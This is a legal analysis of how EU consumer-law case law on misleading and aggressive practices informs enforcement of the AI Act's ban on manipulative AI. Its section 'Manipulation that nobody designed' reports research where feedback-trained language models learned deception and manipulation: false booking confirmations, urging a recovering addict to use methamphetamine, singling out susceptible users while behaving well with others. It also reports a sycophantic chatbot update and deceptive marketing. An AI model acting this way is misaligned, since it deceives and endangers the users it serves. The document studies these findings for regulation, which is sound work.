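# Enforcing Bans on Manipulative AI: What the Case Law on Unfair Commercial Practices Teaches

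## What does the ban on manipulative AI forbid, and why is consumer law its closest precedent?

The Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on AI. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and sorts AI systems by risk. Most face few duties or none, chatbots and deepfakes carry transparency duties, and "high-risk" systems such as credit-scoring tools have to meet detailed requirements. Article 5 prohibits a short list of practices, and the first two concern influence over people's decisions. Article 5(1)(a) bans AI systems that manipulate or deceive people into decisions that do significant harm. Article 5(1)(b) bans AI systems that do such harm by exploiting people's age, disability or social or economic situation.

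Much of this wording is older than the AI Act. The central phrase, to "materially distort" someone's behaviour, comes from the European Union's *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005), or UCPD, which prohibits traders from misleading consumers, putting them under improper pressure or otherwise treating them unfairly. Member states have had to apply its rules since December 2007, so their courts and consumer authorities have spent nearly two decades on the question of how to prove that an outside influence, and not the person's own judgment, produced a decision. AI regulators now face that question for the first time.

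The fullest official interpretation of the ban is the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). The Commission, the EU's executive, published them on 4 February 2025 because Article 96 of the AI Act requires it to issue guidance on how the prohibitions work in practice. The guidelines do not bind courts, so a national judge who finds them unconvincing may depart from them. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, as the Commission acknowledges. The guidelines still matter because they reflect how the Commission's AI Office will coordinate enforcement at EU level, as the law firm Freshfields noted in *EU AI Act unpacked #24* (2025).

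### The four conditions of Article 5(1)(a)

The Commission divides point (a) of the European Union's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices* into four conditions, all of which an authority must establish: someone markets or uses an AI system, the system deploys a certain kind of technique, the technique distorts behaviour, and the distorted behaviour leads to significant harm. The authority must also show a plausible causal chain from the technique through the behaviour to the harm. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* counts this chain as a fifth condition.

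The market condition is the easiest to meet. "Placing on the market" covers any commercial supply in the EU, including access through a website or an API, the connection by which other software calls the system. "Putting into service" covers supply for first use and a firm's deployment of a system it built for itself. "Use" covers everything afterwards. The ban therefore binds both the provider, who develops or markets the system, and the deployer, who uses it professionally. Research and testing before release fall outside the Act, but trials in real-world conditions do not. A private person's purely personal use is also exempt. General-purpose chatbots are not exempt, and the Commission expects their providers to build in safeguards against reasonably foreseeable manipulative behaviour.

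The technique condition has no counterpart in the UCPD's definition of distortion. The AI Act names subliminal, purposefully manipulative and deceptive techniques but defines none of them. On the Commission's reading, subliminal techniques work without the person noticing, such as an image that flashes by too fast to register or a spoken message masked by other sounds. Manipulative techniques undermine a person's free choice, typically by exploiting cognitive biases or a moment of weakness, and the person may be fully aware of them yet unable to resist. The Commission's examples include background audio that raises a user's anxiety and messages tailored to the user's personal data. Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information, as when a chatbot speaks in a relative's cloned voice.

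The Commission also thinks a system can deploy such a technique when no human meant it to, for instance because it learned manipulative behaviour from its training data. That is a broad reading of "purposefully", but the Commission excludes incidental manipulation if the provider took suitable precautions. It also usually excludes ordinary factual errors by a generative model whose provider warned users and added safeguards.

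The Commission's original proposal covered only subliminal techniques, and only in systems intended to change behaviour. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the final text added manipulative and deceptive techniques after amendments from the European Parliament, and extended the ban to systems that merely have the effect of distorting behaviour. Hardly any commercial system uses subliminal techniques, but the broader ban could apply to an ordinary conversation with a chatbot.

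Despite its breadth, the ban does not cover lawful persuasion. Under Recital 29, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, common and legitimate practices such as advertising are not manipulative in themselves. The Commission adds that persuasion is open about its aims, gives accurate information and leaves people able to weigh it up. Consent can matter as well. A language course that teaches through subliminal cues is lawful if learners know about the cues and freely choose them. These markers help in clear cases but are less helpful for judging a sales assistant that tells no lies, discloses that it is an AI and has learned from millions of conversations which true statement will persuade which customer.

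The distortion condition is the part that comes from consumer law. The technique must have the objective or effect of appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they make a decision they would not otherwise have made. The Commission interprets "appreciably" to require a substantial reduction in that ability, well beyond a minor influence.

The last element is significant harm, which may be physical, psychological, financial or economic. The harm may affect the manipulated person, someone else or a group, and it must have happened or be reasonably likely. The Future of Privacy Forum considers the combined threshold high and some of its elements highly subjective. The Commission wants authorities to interpret the prohibitions narrowly because breaches of Article 5 attract the heaviest fines in the Act.

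### Exploiting vulnerability: Article 5(1)(b)

Point (b) has the same market condition and the same requirements of distorted behaviour and significant harm, but instead of using a particular technique, the system must exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation". It need not use a hidden signal or a false statement. One of the Commission's examples is an AI toy that keeps a child playing by offering digital rewards and praise for increasingly risky challenges, such as climbing furniture or handling sharp objects. Another is an algorithm that targets people in poor postcodes with advertisements for predatory loans.

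The list of grounds is closed. Poverty and membership of an ethnic minority count as social or economic situations, and the Commission would include temporary ones such as unemployment, heavy debt or migration status. Loneliness does not qualify, since anyone may be lonely. This gap matters for companion chatbots, although the Commission notes that point (a) can still cover a system that manipulates lonely people.

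Point (b) is easier to prove in one respect, because it does not require the system to "appreciably impair" people's ability to make an informed decision. The Commission explains that the vulnerability already reduces their capacity to decide and to protect themselves. Still, the authority has to show that the system made use of the vulnerability. A model that treats poor people worse because of accidental bias in its training data does not automatically exploit them, but this changes once the provider knows of the unlawful discrimination and the likely significant harm and fails to correct it.

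Many cases will seem to fit both points, so the Commission tells authorities to look for the dominant aspect. Rapid image flashes that would work on anyone belong under point (a), and insurance offers that exploit the reduced cognitive capacity of older customers belong under point (b).

### How the UCPD works

The UCPD covers dealings between a trader and a consumer, meaning a person acting outside any trade or profession. The trader's conduct must be directly connected with promoting, selling or supplying a product, and the rules apply before, during and after the sale. The directive protects the consumer's "transactional decision", which is any decision about whether, how and on what terms to buy, pay for, keep or dispose of a product, or to exercise a contractual right over it. A decision to do nothing counts, so a trader who wears a customer down until she gives up on cancelling has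 influenced a transactional decision. The Court of Justice has extended the term to closely connected steps, such as entering the shop. The European Union (2026) has since widened "product" to include digital services and digital content, without changing the definition of material distortion.

The directive contains three layers of prohibition. The most general comes first in the text, but it makes sense to apply the most specific first.

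The blacklist in Annex I of the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive had 31 entries in 2005 and has grown since. It prohibits, for example, falsely stating that an offer will last only a very limited time, posing as a fellow consumer, and telling customers that the seller's job depends on their purchase. Under Recital 17, these are the only practices an authority may treat as unfair without assessing the individual case. The authority must show that the trader used a listed practice, but not that it affected anyone's decision. The list can be changed only by amending the directive, which is one reason the Digital Fairness Act, the Commission's project for new consumer rules online, is of interest.

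If nothing on the blacklist fits, the authority checks whether the practice is misleading or aggressive. A practice is misleading if it contains false information, leaves out information the consumer needs, or deceives through its overall presentation even though every fact in it is correct. It is aggressive if harassment, coercion or undue influence significantly impairs the consumer's freedom of choice. Undue influence means exploiting a position of power to apply pressure, with or without a threat of force. In both cases, the practice must also cause the consumer to take a transactional decision they would not otherwise have taken, or be likely to do so.

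A practice that these rules do not cover may still fall under the general clause in Article 5(2). To do so, it must breach professional diligence, meaning the skill and care that consumers may reasonably expect of a trader under honest market practice or good faith. It must also materially distort, or be likely to materially distort, the economic behaviour of the average consumer, whom EU law takes to be reasonably well informed and observant.

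### What the drafters copied, dropped and added

Article 2(e) of the UCPD defines what it means to materially distort behaviour. The table sets its wording beside that of the AI Act.

| Element | UCPD, Article 2(e) | AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | "using a commercial practice" | marketing, putting into service or using an AI system | Commercial setting dropped |
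| Person protected | "the consumer" | "a person or a group of persons" | Consumer dropped |
| Means | any commercial practice | subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Technique added |
| Impairment | "appreciably impair the consumer's ability to make an informed decision" | "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision" | Copied |
| Resulting decision | "a transactional decision that he would not have taken otherwise" | "a decision that they would not have otherwise taken" | Copied without "transactional" |
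| Consequence | none beyond the decision | "significant harm", actual or reasonably likely | Harm added |

The AI Act copies its definition of "material distortion" from the UCPD, where the term belongs to the general clause. The UCPD's rules on misleading practices do not use it. Under those rules, an authority must show that a practice deceives, or is likely to, and that it is likely to change a transactional decision, but it does not have to show appreciable impairment separately. The AI Act applies the general clause's definition to deceptive techniques as well, and adds a harm requirement. An AI regulator therefore has to prove more elements against a deceptive chatbot than a consumer authority would for the same lie.

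The two laws also use the word "likely" differently. The UCPD covers practices that distort behaviour or are likely to do so. In the AI Act, "reasonably likely" applies to the harm, while the distortion must be the system's objective or its effect. A company could argue that a distortion counts as an effect only once it has occurred. The Commission rejects this argument in its guidelines, citing consistency with consumer law. It says the distortion need not have fully materialised if there are sufficient indications that the system is capable of it. The Act's preventive purpose supports that view, but the guidelines do not bind courts, and the Court of Justice has not yet ruled on the question.

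Beyond this one word, the Commission calls the UCPD a possible "source of inspiration" for the whole concept of material distortion. It reasons that recital 29 describes the AI ban as complementary to the directive, so the two laws must work consistently. This argument is sound for the words copied from the UCPD, but it cannot help with the technique and harm conditions, which have no equivalent in the directive. It is also in slight tension with the Commission's call for a narrow reading of the ban, because the UCPD's declared purpose is a high level of consumer protection.

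Other EU laws also deal with manipulation, but none is as close a precedent as the UCPD. Media law has long prohibited subliminal techniques in commercial communications, as Radel-Cormann (2025) points out in *Prohibited AI practices*, but these are only one of the kinds of technique the AI Act covers. The Digital Services Act bans similar conduct by forbidding online platforms to design interfaces that deceive or manipulate their users, but it applies only to those platforms. Data protection law requires personal data to be processed fairly, but the manipulation of decisions is not its main subject. Only the UCPD defines a distorted decision in nearly the same words as the AI Act, and it applies to every trade.

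### Where the two laws overlap

Suppose an investment firm's chatbot assures older customers that a worthless scheme is safe, and they lose most of their savings. Consumer law applies because the chatbot misled customers into buying by giving false information about the product's benefits and risks. The ban on manipulative AI also applies because the chatbot used a deceptive technique that caused serious financial harm, though Article 5(1)(b) fits better if the firm set out to exploit the customers' declining faculties.

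Suppose a shop's chatbot tells a customer that the discount on a pair of headphones ends in ten minutes, when it runs all month. The UCPD's blacklist covers this directly. The AI Act almost certainly does not, because a hasty purchase of headphones is not a significant harm. The same goes for much everyday manipulation in online shops, however skilful the AI.

The AI Act applies without the UCPD when there is no sale. A caller who uses a cloned voice to pose as a man's daughter and talks him into transferring his savings is not promoting a product, so the UCPD does not apply. The AI Act covers the deception, and its exemption for personal use does not protect the caller, because the Commission does not accept criminal activity as purely personal.

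There is some disagreement about which law should govern cases that fall under both. Pappalardo (2025), in *Harmful Manipulation, Deception and Exploitation*, considers whether the UCPD might prevail as the more specific law and concludes that it does not, because the two prohibitions do not match exactly. In her view, the directive governs where the only consequence is an unwanted purchase and the AI Act governs where there is significant harm, with both applying in some mixed cases, such as a small financial loss combined with serious damage to health. The Commission accepts more overlap, holding that the same practice can infringe both laws and face enforcement under each. This view fits the AI Act better, since Article 2(9) leaves consumer protection law fully applicable to AI systems.

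### When the ban took effect

The ban, the fines and the enforcement powers have separate start dates. Under the European Union's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, the prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025, and the Commission reads them as covering systems already on the market by then. The chapter on penalties followed on 2 August 2025. The chapter on market surveillance, which lets authorities investigate AI systems and act against them, fell under the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* also gives that date for the start of enforcement, although the Commission's guidelines had given August 2025 for both enforcement and penalties.

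For eighteen months, companies had a duty that no authority could enforce with the Act's own powers. The Commission maintained that the prohibitions had direct effect during that time, so that people affected by a manipulative system could ask a national court for an interim injunction.

In July 2026 the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the rules on high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 but did not delay the manipulation ban. It also added two prohibitions to Article 5, which apply from 2 December 2026. They cover AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent and systems that generate child sexual abuse material. For providers, the prohibitions depend on whether a system is intended to produce such material or foreseeably produces it because it lacks adequate safeguards. An authority can enforce them without showing that the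 system changed anyone's decision.

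## What must be proved to show that people were misled, and does intent matter?

Between 2013 and 2016 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) settled most of what an authority has to prove against a misleading trader. The four most important judgments arose from small disputes over a laptop that was not in the shop, a ski brochure, a typing error and a television subscription. The Court rejected almost all of the companies' defences, which an AI developer could also raise: that they had taken every precaution, that they had made an honest mistake, that it had happened only once, and that there was no room to explain.

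### Which decisions count

In March 2008 a group of Italian supermarkets advertised "Reductions of up to 50%", and its leaflet included a laptop at a promotional price. When a customer went to the shop in Trento during the promotion, the laptop was not available. He complained to Italy's competition authority, the AGCM, which also enforces consumer law. The AGCM fined two companies in the group. Their appeal reached Italy's Council of State, which noticed that translations of the UCPD differed. The English and French texts required both a deceptive practice and a likely effect on a consumer's decision. The Italian and German texts could be read as requiring only one of the two.

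In *Trento Sviluppo v AGCM* (2013), the CJEU held that an authority must show both that a commercial practice contains false information or is likely to deceive consumers, and that it is likely to lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. The court relied on the directive's purpose, which is to stop practices that distort consumers' behaviour, rather than on any single language version. A false statement that could not change anyone's decision is therefore not a misleading practice.

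This is the main requirement in a misleading-practice case, and in the same judgment the Court made it fairly easy to meet. A "transactional decision" includes any decision directly related to a purchase, such as whether to enter the shop. The man in Trento bought nothing, but the leaflet had brought him to a supermarket he might not otherwise have visited, and that can be enough. The Commission's 2021 guidance on the directive also counts the decision to keep using an online service, for instance by continuing to scroll through a feed. On that view, a chatbot that misleads a user into continuing a conversation could affect a transactional decision.

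The Court quoted the full definition of material distortion, including the words "appreciably impair", but its answer included only the changed decision. It may be stricter about impairment under the AI Act, where impairment is part of the prohibition itself.

### Careful companies and single mistakes

Team4 Travel, an agency in Innsbruck, sold ski courses and winter holidays to British school groups. Its brochure for winter 2012 described some hotels as "exclusive", meaning that no other tour operator could offer them on the dates shown. The agency's director had asked the hotels about existing bookings and made sure they had no space for another group. The contracts barred the hotels from releasing the beds without written consent and set penalties for a breach. The hotels nevertheless let a rival agency, CHS Tour Services, reserve beds for the same dates, and Team4 Travel sent out its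 brochures without knowing this. When CHS asked for an order against the exclusivity claim, two Austrian courts refused it because Team4 Travel had been as careful as anyone could expect.

In *CHS Tour Services GmbH contre Team4 Travel GmbH* (2013), the CJEU held that a trader's care is irrelevant to whether a practice is misleading. The directive's general clause requires a breach of professional diligence, but its article on misleading practices does not, and the Court declined to add that requirement. It reasoned that the specific rules on misleading and aggressive practices would have no practical significance if authorities also had to show that all the conditions of the general clause were met. *Diligence cannot undo unfairness* (2013), a blog post on the judgment, reproduces the main passages.

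Three months later, the Court made this slightly less clear in Trento Sviluppo, where it wrote that misleading practices "must necessarily combine all the constituent elements" of unfairness. Taken literally, that would restore the diligence requirement. The Court evidently meant only the effect on decisions, because in 2015 it confirmed the ski ruling without qualification.

The CJEU's *UPC Magyarorszag* (2015) arose from a clerical error. Mr Szabó, a Hungarian cable television customer, wanted to cancel his subscription from the last day he had paid for. When he asked his provider, UPC, for that date, it told him 10 February 2011 instead of 10 January. He cancelled from the February date, and UPC billed him 5,243 forints (less than €20) for a period in which he was also paying another provider. The consumer inspectorate fined UPC 25,000 forints (under €100), but a Budapest court overturned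 the fine. The court reasoned that UPC had not meant to mislead anyone, that a single clerical error was not a "practice", and that Mr Szabó could have found the right date elsewhere.

The CJEU disagreed on every point. The directive sets no minimum number of incidents or victims, and if it did, a customer would have to find other people the company had harmed, which is extremely difficult. The court held that it was "entirely irrelevant" that the error was unintentional, and that the small size of the loss and the customer's chance to check the date were also irrelevant. It was enough that UPC had given objectively wrong information that could adversely influence the customer's decision.

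This last statement went further than the case required, because the wrong date plainly had changed Mr Szabó's decision and cost him money. But the Court based it on the word "likely" in the directive. The European Commission also concludes that nobody has to prove that a consumer's behaviour actually changed, citing a passage of the later Canal Digital judgment.

Intent still matters for the penalty. The CJEU left it to national courts to check that a sanction is proportionate, and allowed them to consider how often the practice occurred, whether it was intentional and how much harm it did.

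A shop whose customer-service chatbot gives one person the wrong cancellation date is in much the same position as UPC. The shop could not defend itself by showing that the chatbot is right 99.9% of the time or that nobody foresaw the error, though both facts might reduce the fine.

### What companies leave out

Canal Digital Danmark, which sold television packages, was prosecuted in Denmark over its advertising, and the criminal case reached the European Union's highest court. The advertisements highlighted a monthly price of 99 or 149 kroner. Customers also had to pay 389 kroner every six months for a "card service", a charge the advertisements omitted or showed less prominently. It raised the cheaper package's price to about 164 kroner a month, roughly two-thirds more than the highlighted price.

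An omission can mislead as much as a false statement. Article 7 of the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive covers traders who leave out information that the average consumer needs to make an informed decision, or who provide it unclearly or too late. Authorities must consider "the limitations of the communication medium" when they assess an omission, so Canal Digital could point out that a television spot is short and that a website has room for the details.

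The CJEU allowed this argument against a charge of omission but not against a charge of active deception, according to IPPT's *Dividing subscription fees into monthly and six-monthly components* (2016), a note on a case-law website. A trader who splits a price and highlights one part, so that the average consumer wrongly thinks the offer is cheap, cannot use the shortness of the spot as an excuse. The law firm Eubelius' *Advertisements highlighting only part of the total price* explains that even for omissions, the medium's limits count only if they made it impossible to include all the material information. The Court added that a trader can supply every item on the directive's list of required information and still mislead.

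The lack-of-space argument will rarely help a chatbot provider, because a chat window has room for almost any explanation. It may be stronger for voice assistants, which cannot read out a page of conditions before every answer. But an assistant that mentions only the attractive part of a price would be in the same position as Canal Digital.

### DeepSeek and the missing warning

The AGCM applied the rule on omissions to a chatbot in 2025. In April of that year it opened a case against the two Chinese companies behind DeepSeek, alleging that they had not properly warned users about hallucinations, the wrong or invented statements that language models sometimes present as fact. DeepSeek displayed a notice under the chat box, "Generated by AI, for reference only", but only in English, even to people who wrote to it in Italian.

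AGCOM's *Delibera 273/25/CONS* (2025), a decision on the same case by Italy's communications regulator, sets out the AGCM's legal theory. The AGCM treats choosing DeepSeek over a competitor's chatbot as a transactional decision. It argues that people who get no adequate warning make that choice in the mistaken belief that they can fully rely on the answers, which is more serious because they may ask about health, money or the law. DeepSeek is free and ran no advertising campaigns in Italy, so the AGCM was extending the directive's protection to a choice that cost users nothing.

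The theory has a practical advantage, because the authority did not need to treat any particular wrong answer as a misleading statement. That could have been difficult, since a false answer about medicine is not a claim about DeepSeek's product. UPC's error, by contrast, concerned the customer's own contract. The missing warning does concern the product, because it is about how reliable the chatbot is.

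DeepSeek replied that no provider knows how to eliminate hallucinations. It said it had met its duty of diligence by improving its training data and letting its models consult outside sources before answering, and that its notices already gave users enough information. The diligence argument would probably have failed in court. CHS Tour Services concerned a false statement, but the Court's reasoning also applies to the article on omissions.

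The companies offered commitments, so no court had to decide. On 16 December 2025 the AGCM (2025) made these binding and closed the case without establishing an infringement. DeepSeek had 90 days to add a permanent notice in Italian under the chat box, stating that answers may contain inaccuracies and should always be checked. Similar notices were to appear on the sign-up page and inside answers on sensitive topics such as medicine, law and finance. DeepSeek also promised to translate its terms of use and to reduce hallucinations through better training. If it breaks the commitments, it faces a fine of €10,000 to €10 million.

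The AGCM thought the new notices answered its objection even without the technical work. It judged them effective because of their wording, language and visual prominence, and mentioned no test with actual users in its decision. Similar cases against the French company Mistral and the chatbot service NOVA AI ended the same way (AGCM, *The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information on "hallucination" risks*, 2026).

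These cases are weak precedents. The AGCM obtained better warnings fairly quickly, but it never had to prove that the old notice was unlawful or that it was likely to change anyone's choice of chatbot. The decision also does not bind other providers. GALA's *Transparency of information and generative artificial intelligence*, a commentary from a network of advertising lawyers, still treats it as a clear signal that the AGCM expects a notice that is always visible and in the user's own language.

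Such a notice also matters under the AI Act, because the European Commission's exception for hallucinations depends partly on whether the provider has warned users. The exception may not apply to systems intended for or deployed in sensitive areas such as health. A missing warning can by itself infringe the UCPD, but under the AI Act it would only remove one of the provider's defences, and the authority would still have to prove the rest of its case.

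### What the AI Act adds

The table compares what an authority must prove in a misleading-practices case with what it must prove under the AI Act's manipulation ban.

| Does the authority have to prove ... | UCPD, misleading practices | AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) |
|---|---|---|
| that the company meant to mislead? | No; relevant only to the penalty | Disputed |
| that the company was careless? | No | Not formally, but precautions can help the provider |
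| that it happened more than once? | No | No, but the number of people affected bears on whether harm is significant |
| that someone suffered a loss? | No | Significant harm, or its reasonable likelihood |
| that the practice misled an actual person? | No, if it was likely to mislead | Not on the Commission's reading |
| an effect on a decision? | Yes, a likely one | Yes, with an appreciably impaired ability to decide |

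UPC's €20 mistake would clearly fail the AI Act's harm test, so an authority that relies on the Act needs a much more serious case than one that relies on consumer law. The authority may also have to prove intent.

### The word "purposefully"

Article 5(1)(a) covers "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" that have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting behaviour. The word "purposefully" suggests that the ban requires an intent to manipulate, but "effect" suggests that it does not.

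Lawyers for an AI company could make a respectable case that intent is necessary. Legislators presumably included "purposefully" for a reason, and the word is at least as strong in other languages, with "absichtlich" in German and "délibérément" in French. The word "effect" need not contradict this. The law could require a company to choose a manipulative technique on purpose, but not to foresee how strongly it would distort behaviour. For example, the designers of a companion app might write guilt-inducing messages for users who try to log off, wanting only more usage and not wanting anyone to lose sleep or a job. On this reading, the ban would apply to them if serious harm followed, but not to a company whose model had picked up such messages by itself.

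Recital 29 of the Act helps this argument. Under it, an authority may not be able to assume an "intention to distort behaviour" when the distortion results from factors outside the AI system and beyond the control of the provider or deployer. The legislators would have had little reason to write this if intention never mattered.

The European Commission disagrees. It asks whether a technique is designed to undermine people's free choice or objectively aims to do so, which places the purpose in the technique rather than in a person. The Commission supports this with the Act's definition of an AI system, which includes systems with implicit objectives, so a system can pursue a manipulative objective that nobody programmed. The Commission also discusses "purposefully manipulative" and "deceptive" techniques under separate headings and applies "purposefully" only to the first. If that is right,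 the dispute about intent mainly concerns manipulation without deception.

The recital gives the Commission only limited support. Under the recital, the provider or deployer need not intend significant harm. But a person can intend to manipulate without intending harm, as the designers of the companion app did, and the recital does not cover a company that intends neither.

The drafting history is ambiguous too. Parliament's amendments extended the ban to unintended effects, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, but they also added "purposefully". Trento Sviluppo offers a way to resolve conflicts between translations, but here two parts of the same sentence conflict in every language.

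The intent reading probably fits the grammar better. The Commission's reading fits the Act's purpose better, because people need protection from a manipulative system whether or not anyone planned the manipulation. It also matches the consumer law from which the definition comes. The Court has tended to put purpose first in consumer cases, but it might be more cautious with a prohibition that carries fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

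The Commission makes an exception for incidental manipulation if the provider has taken appropriate precautions. Consumer law makes no such exception, and the Court denied Team4 Travel a similar defence. The Commission has in effect replaced a test of intent with something like a test of care.

Fines may depend on fault even if the prohibition does not. Article 99 of the AI Act lists whether the infringement was intentional or negligent among the factors for setting a fine, as does the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. In *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023), the Court inferred from the GDPR's rules that an authority may fine a company only for an intentional or negligent infringement. If the Court reads the AI Act the same way, an authority could order a provider that was not at fault to withdraw a manipulative system, but could not fine the provider.

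### Manipulation that nobody designed

These readings differ most for a system that learned to manipulate in training. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained language models to win approval from simulated users, much as a company might train its chatbot on customers' thumbs-up clicks. The researchers did not tell the models to manipulate anyone, but manipulation earned approval and the models reliably learned it. For example, a booking assistant told users that a booking had succeeded when it had failed. In a therapy-style chat, a model encouraged a recovering addict to take a small amount of methamphetamine to get through the week.

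Even when only 2% of the simulated users were susceptible to such tactics, the models learned to identify those users and behaved properly with everyone else. The researchers tried further safety training and a second model that filtered out bad answers during training. Both remedies helped in some settings and backfired in others, sometimes by making the manipulation subtler.

The experiment used small models and simulated its users with other language models, so it showed only that this kind of training can produce manipulation. Later evidence makes the problem look less artificial. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT within days because it flattered users and endorsed their doubtful ideas. OpenAI said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. Batu El and James Zou, in *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), trained models to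 compete for simulated customers. Sales rose by 6.3% and deceptive marketing by 14%, although the models had been instructed to be truthful.

If a trader uses the assistant to sell its services, the false booking confirmation is an easy case in consumer law. The trader has given a customer wrong information that can influence decisions, for instance by stopping the customer from booking elsewhere. Under CHS Tour Services and UPC, it does not matter that the trader was careful or that nobody expected the assistant to behave this way.

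If the AI Act requires intent, the developer has a good defence, because it aimed only to satisfy users. That defence weakens if the developer releases the system after its own tests have revealed the problem, since a court may well consider that purposeful. An authority would then look for evidence of intent in company documents, which have provided it in cases about dark patterns. A developer that never tested for manipulation would therefore be legally safer than one that did.

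The Commission's reading avoids this bad incentive. It expressly includes deception that a system learned because it improved performance, and tactics that a model uses repeatedly on the same kind of person are hardly incidental. But it is hard to decide which precautions are "appropriate". A developer could have applied the remedies that backfired in the experiment, and its model could have passed the usual tests, which are unlikely to include many of the susceptible 2%. The harm requirement would distinguish the two examples, because advice to take methamphetamine is reasonably likely to cause significant harm and losing a restaurant table is not.

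Article 5(1)(b), on the exploitation of vulnerabilities, does not contain the word "purposefully". An authority can therefore use it to avoid the problem of proving purpose, but only if the model exploits a person's age, disability or social or economic situation.

### Texas chose intent

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, takes the opposite approach and requires intent. It prohibits developing or deploying an AI system in a manner that "intentionally aims" to incite or encourage people to harm themselves, harm others or commit crimes. An earlier bill had borrowed much of the EU's formula, including its coverage of systems that merely have the effect of distorting behaviour, but the legislature dropped that language.

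The Texas attorney general, who alone can enforce the law, does not have to show an impaired decision or any actual harm, which makes a case simpler in that respect than one under the AI Act. But the case depends on the company's intent, so the methamphetamine advice would be lawful under this provision if the developer wanted only good ratings. The law also gives companies 60 days to correct a violation and a defence if they discover it through their own testing.

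American law on deception does not generally require intent. The Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer authority, can establish a deceptive practice without it, much as a European authority can under the UCPD. By requiring intent, Texas has made AI manipulation harder to prove than an ordinary misleading advertisement. Its rule clearly covers a developer who sets out to build a chatbot that encourages suicide or crime, but commercial developers rarely have that aim.

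## When does persuasion become an aggressive practice?

A companion app can make users feel guilty for logging off without telling them anything false, so the rules on misleading practices may not help them. Articles 8 and 9 of the UCPD, on aggressive practices, deal with this kind of conduct. *Commercial Practices, Aggressive*, in the Max Planck Encyclopedia of European Private Law, explains that these articles protect a consumer's freedom to choose, while the rules on misleading practices protect the basis of the choice.

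Article 8 names harassment, coercion and undue influence, but the directive defines only undue influence. Undue influence requires both a position of power and pressure that significantly limits the consumer's ability to make an informed decision.

Article 9 lists the factors that authorities must take into account:

- the timing, location, nature or persistence of the practice;
- threatening or abusive language or behaviour;
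- the exploitation of a misfortune or circumstance grave enough to impair the consumer's judgement, if the trader knows of it;
- onerous or disproportionate obstacles, outside the contract itself, for consumers who want to use their rights, for instance to cancel or switch provider;
- threats to do something that the law does not allow.

The easiest national cases involve a threat or an obstacle. The European Commission (2016) collected several in guidance it has since replaced. A Slovak court found it aggressive to tell debtors that their names would appear in the local media. The Polish consumer authority fined a debt collector that misled debtors about what would happen if they did not pay at once and put them under psychological pressure. Italy's AGCM fined a telecoms company for delaying and preventing its customers' moves to another provider. The same conduct by a chatbot would be no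 harder to judge. The two leading CJEU cases concerned much milder conduct and are more useful for deciding when persuasion becomes aggressive.

### SIM cards with the services switched on

In March 2012 the AGCM fined two mobile operators, Wind €200,000 and Vodafone €250,000, for selling SIM cards with voicemail and internet access already active. Customers paid for using these services unless they asked the operator to turn them off, and the operators had not properly told them about the services or what they cost. Some apps connected to the internet without the phone owners' knowledge. The AGCM classified this as an aggressive practice. A regional court annulled the fines, holding that the matter belonged to the telecoms regulator. On appeal, the Council of State was also unsure whether failing to inform customers could be "undue influence", and it referred the question to the CJEU.

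Manuel Campos Sánchez-Bordona, the Advocate General who advised the judges on the case, thought that merely failing to inform customers was not an aggressive practice, according to a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union (2018).

The Court of Justice of the European Union avoided this question in *Wind Tre* (2018). It saw no need to examine the practice under Articles 8 and 9 because the blacklist was enough. The blacklist prohibits "inertia selling", which means demanding payment for something the consumer did not ask for. The Court reasoned that consumers have asked for a service only if they chose it freely, and that they cannot choose freely without clear information about its existence and price. It did not matter that customers had to dial a number to hear their voicemail, or that they could have turned everything off, because people are unlikely to turn off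 a service they have never heard of.

The judgment is therefore weaker authority on pressure than it looks. The heading of the Court's press release, *The sale of SIM cards on which services that can incur fees* (2018), describes the operators' conduct as an aggressive practice, but the conduct counts as aggressive only because the blacklist classes inertia selling that way. The case would help against an AI assistant that adds a paid feature to a user's account and bills for it, but not much against one that persuades the user to ask for the feature, as long as the user knows the price.

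### The courier at the door

Orange Polska, a Polish telecoms company, let customers choose a contract on its website, where they could read the standard terms. A courier then brought the paper contract, which customers had to sign while the courier was there, along with a declaration that they had read and accepted all the documents. Anyone who wanted more time had to go to a shop or place a new order. The Polish authority considered this aggressive because customers could not read the terms freely with a courier waiting, and ordered the company to stop. A court annulled the order, and the dispute reached the Polish Supreme Court, which referred it to the CJEU.

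Campos Sánchez-Bordona, again the Advocate General, rejected Orange Polska's argument that influence could be undue only if it was unlawful. The blog post *AG Campos Sánchez-Bordona's opinion on Orange Polska (C-628/17)* (2019) also reports his advice that a courier should not insist on a signature or hint at penalties or worse terms later, and should offer to come back another day. He would expect more of the trader's own staff than of an outside courier, because staff should be able to answer questions.

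In June 2019 the CJEU agreed that lawful influence can be undue, but it required the authority to show more than the courier's presence. As Hacker and Kas (2019) explain in *European Union Litigation*, undue influence must actively involve "the forced conditioning of the consumer's will" through some degree of pressure. If customers had been able to read the terms beforehand, the practice was not aggressive. Even if they had not, the authority still had to identify conduct that put them under pressure, which the Court described as conduct that makes consumers uncomfortable and so confuses their thinking about the decision.

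In the Court's examples, a courier might say that anyone who delays will get less favourable conditions, or risks contractual penalties or suspension of the service. The courier might also say that a refusal could lead to a bad assessment from their employer.

In every example, customers hear that someone will be worse off if they refuse. The remark may even be true, since some employers do mark couriers down for failed deliveries. A trader may therefore put customers in an awkward situation, but may not attach a bad consequence to refusing.

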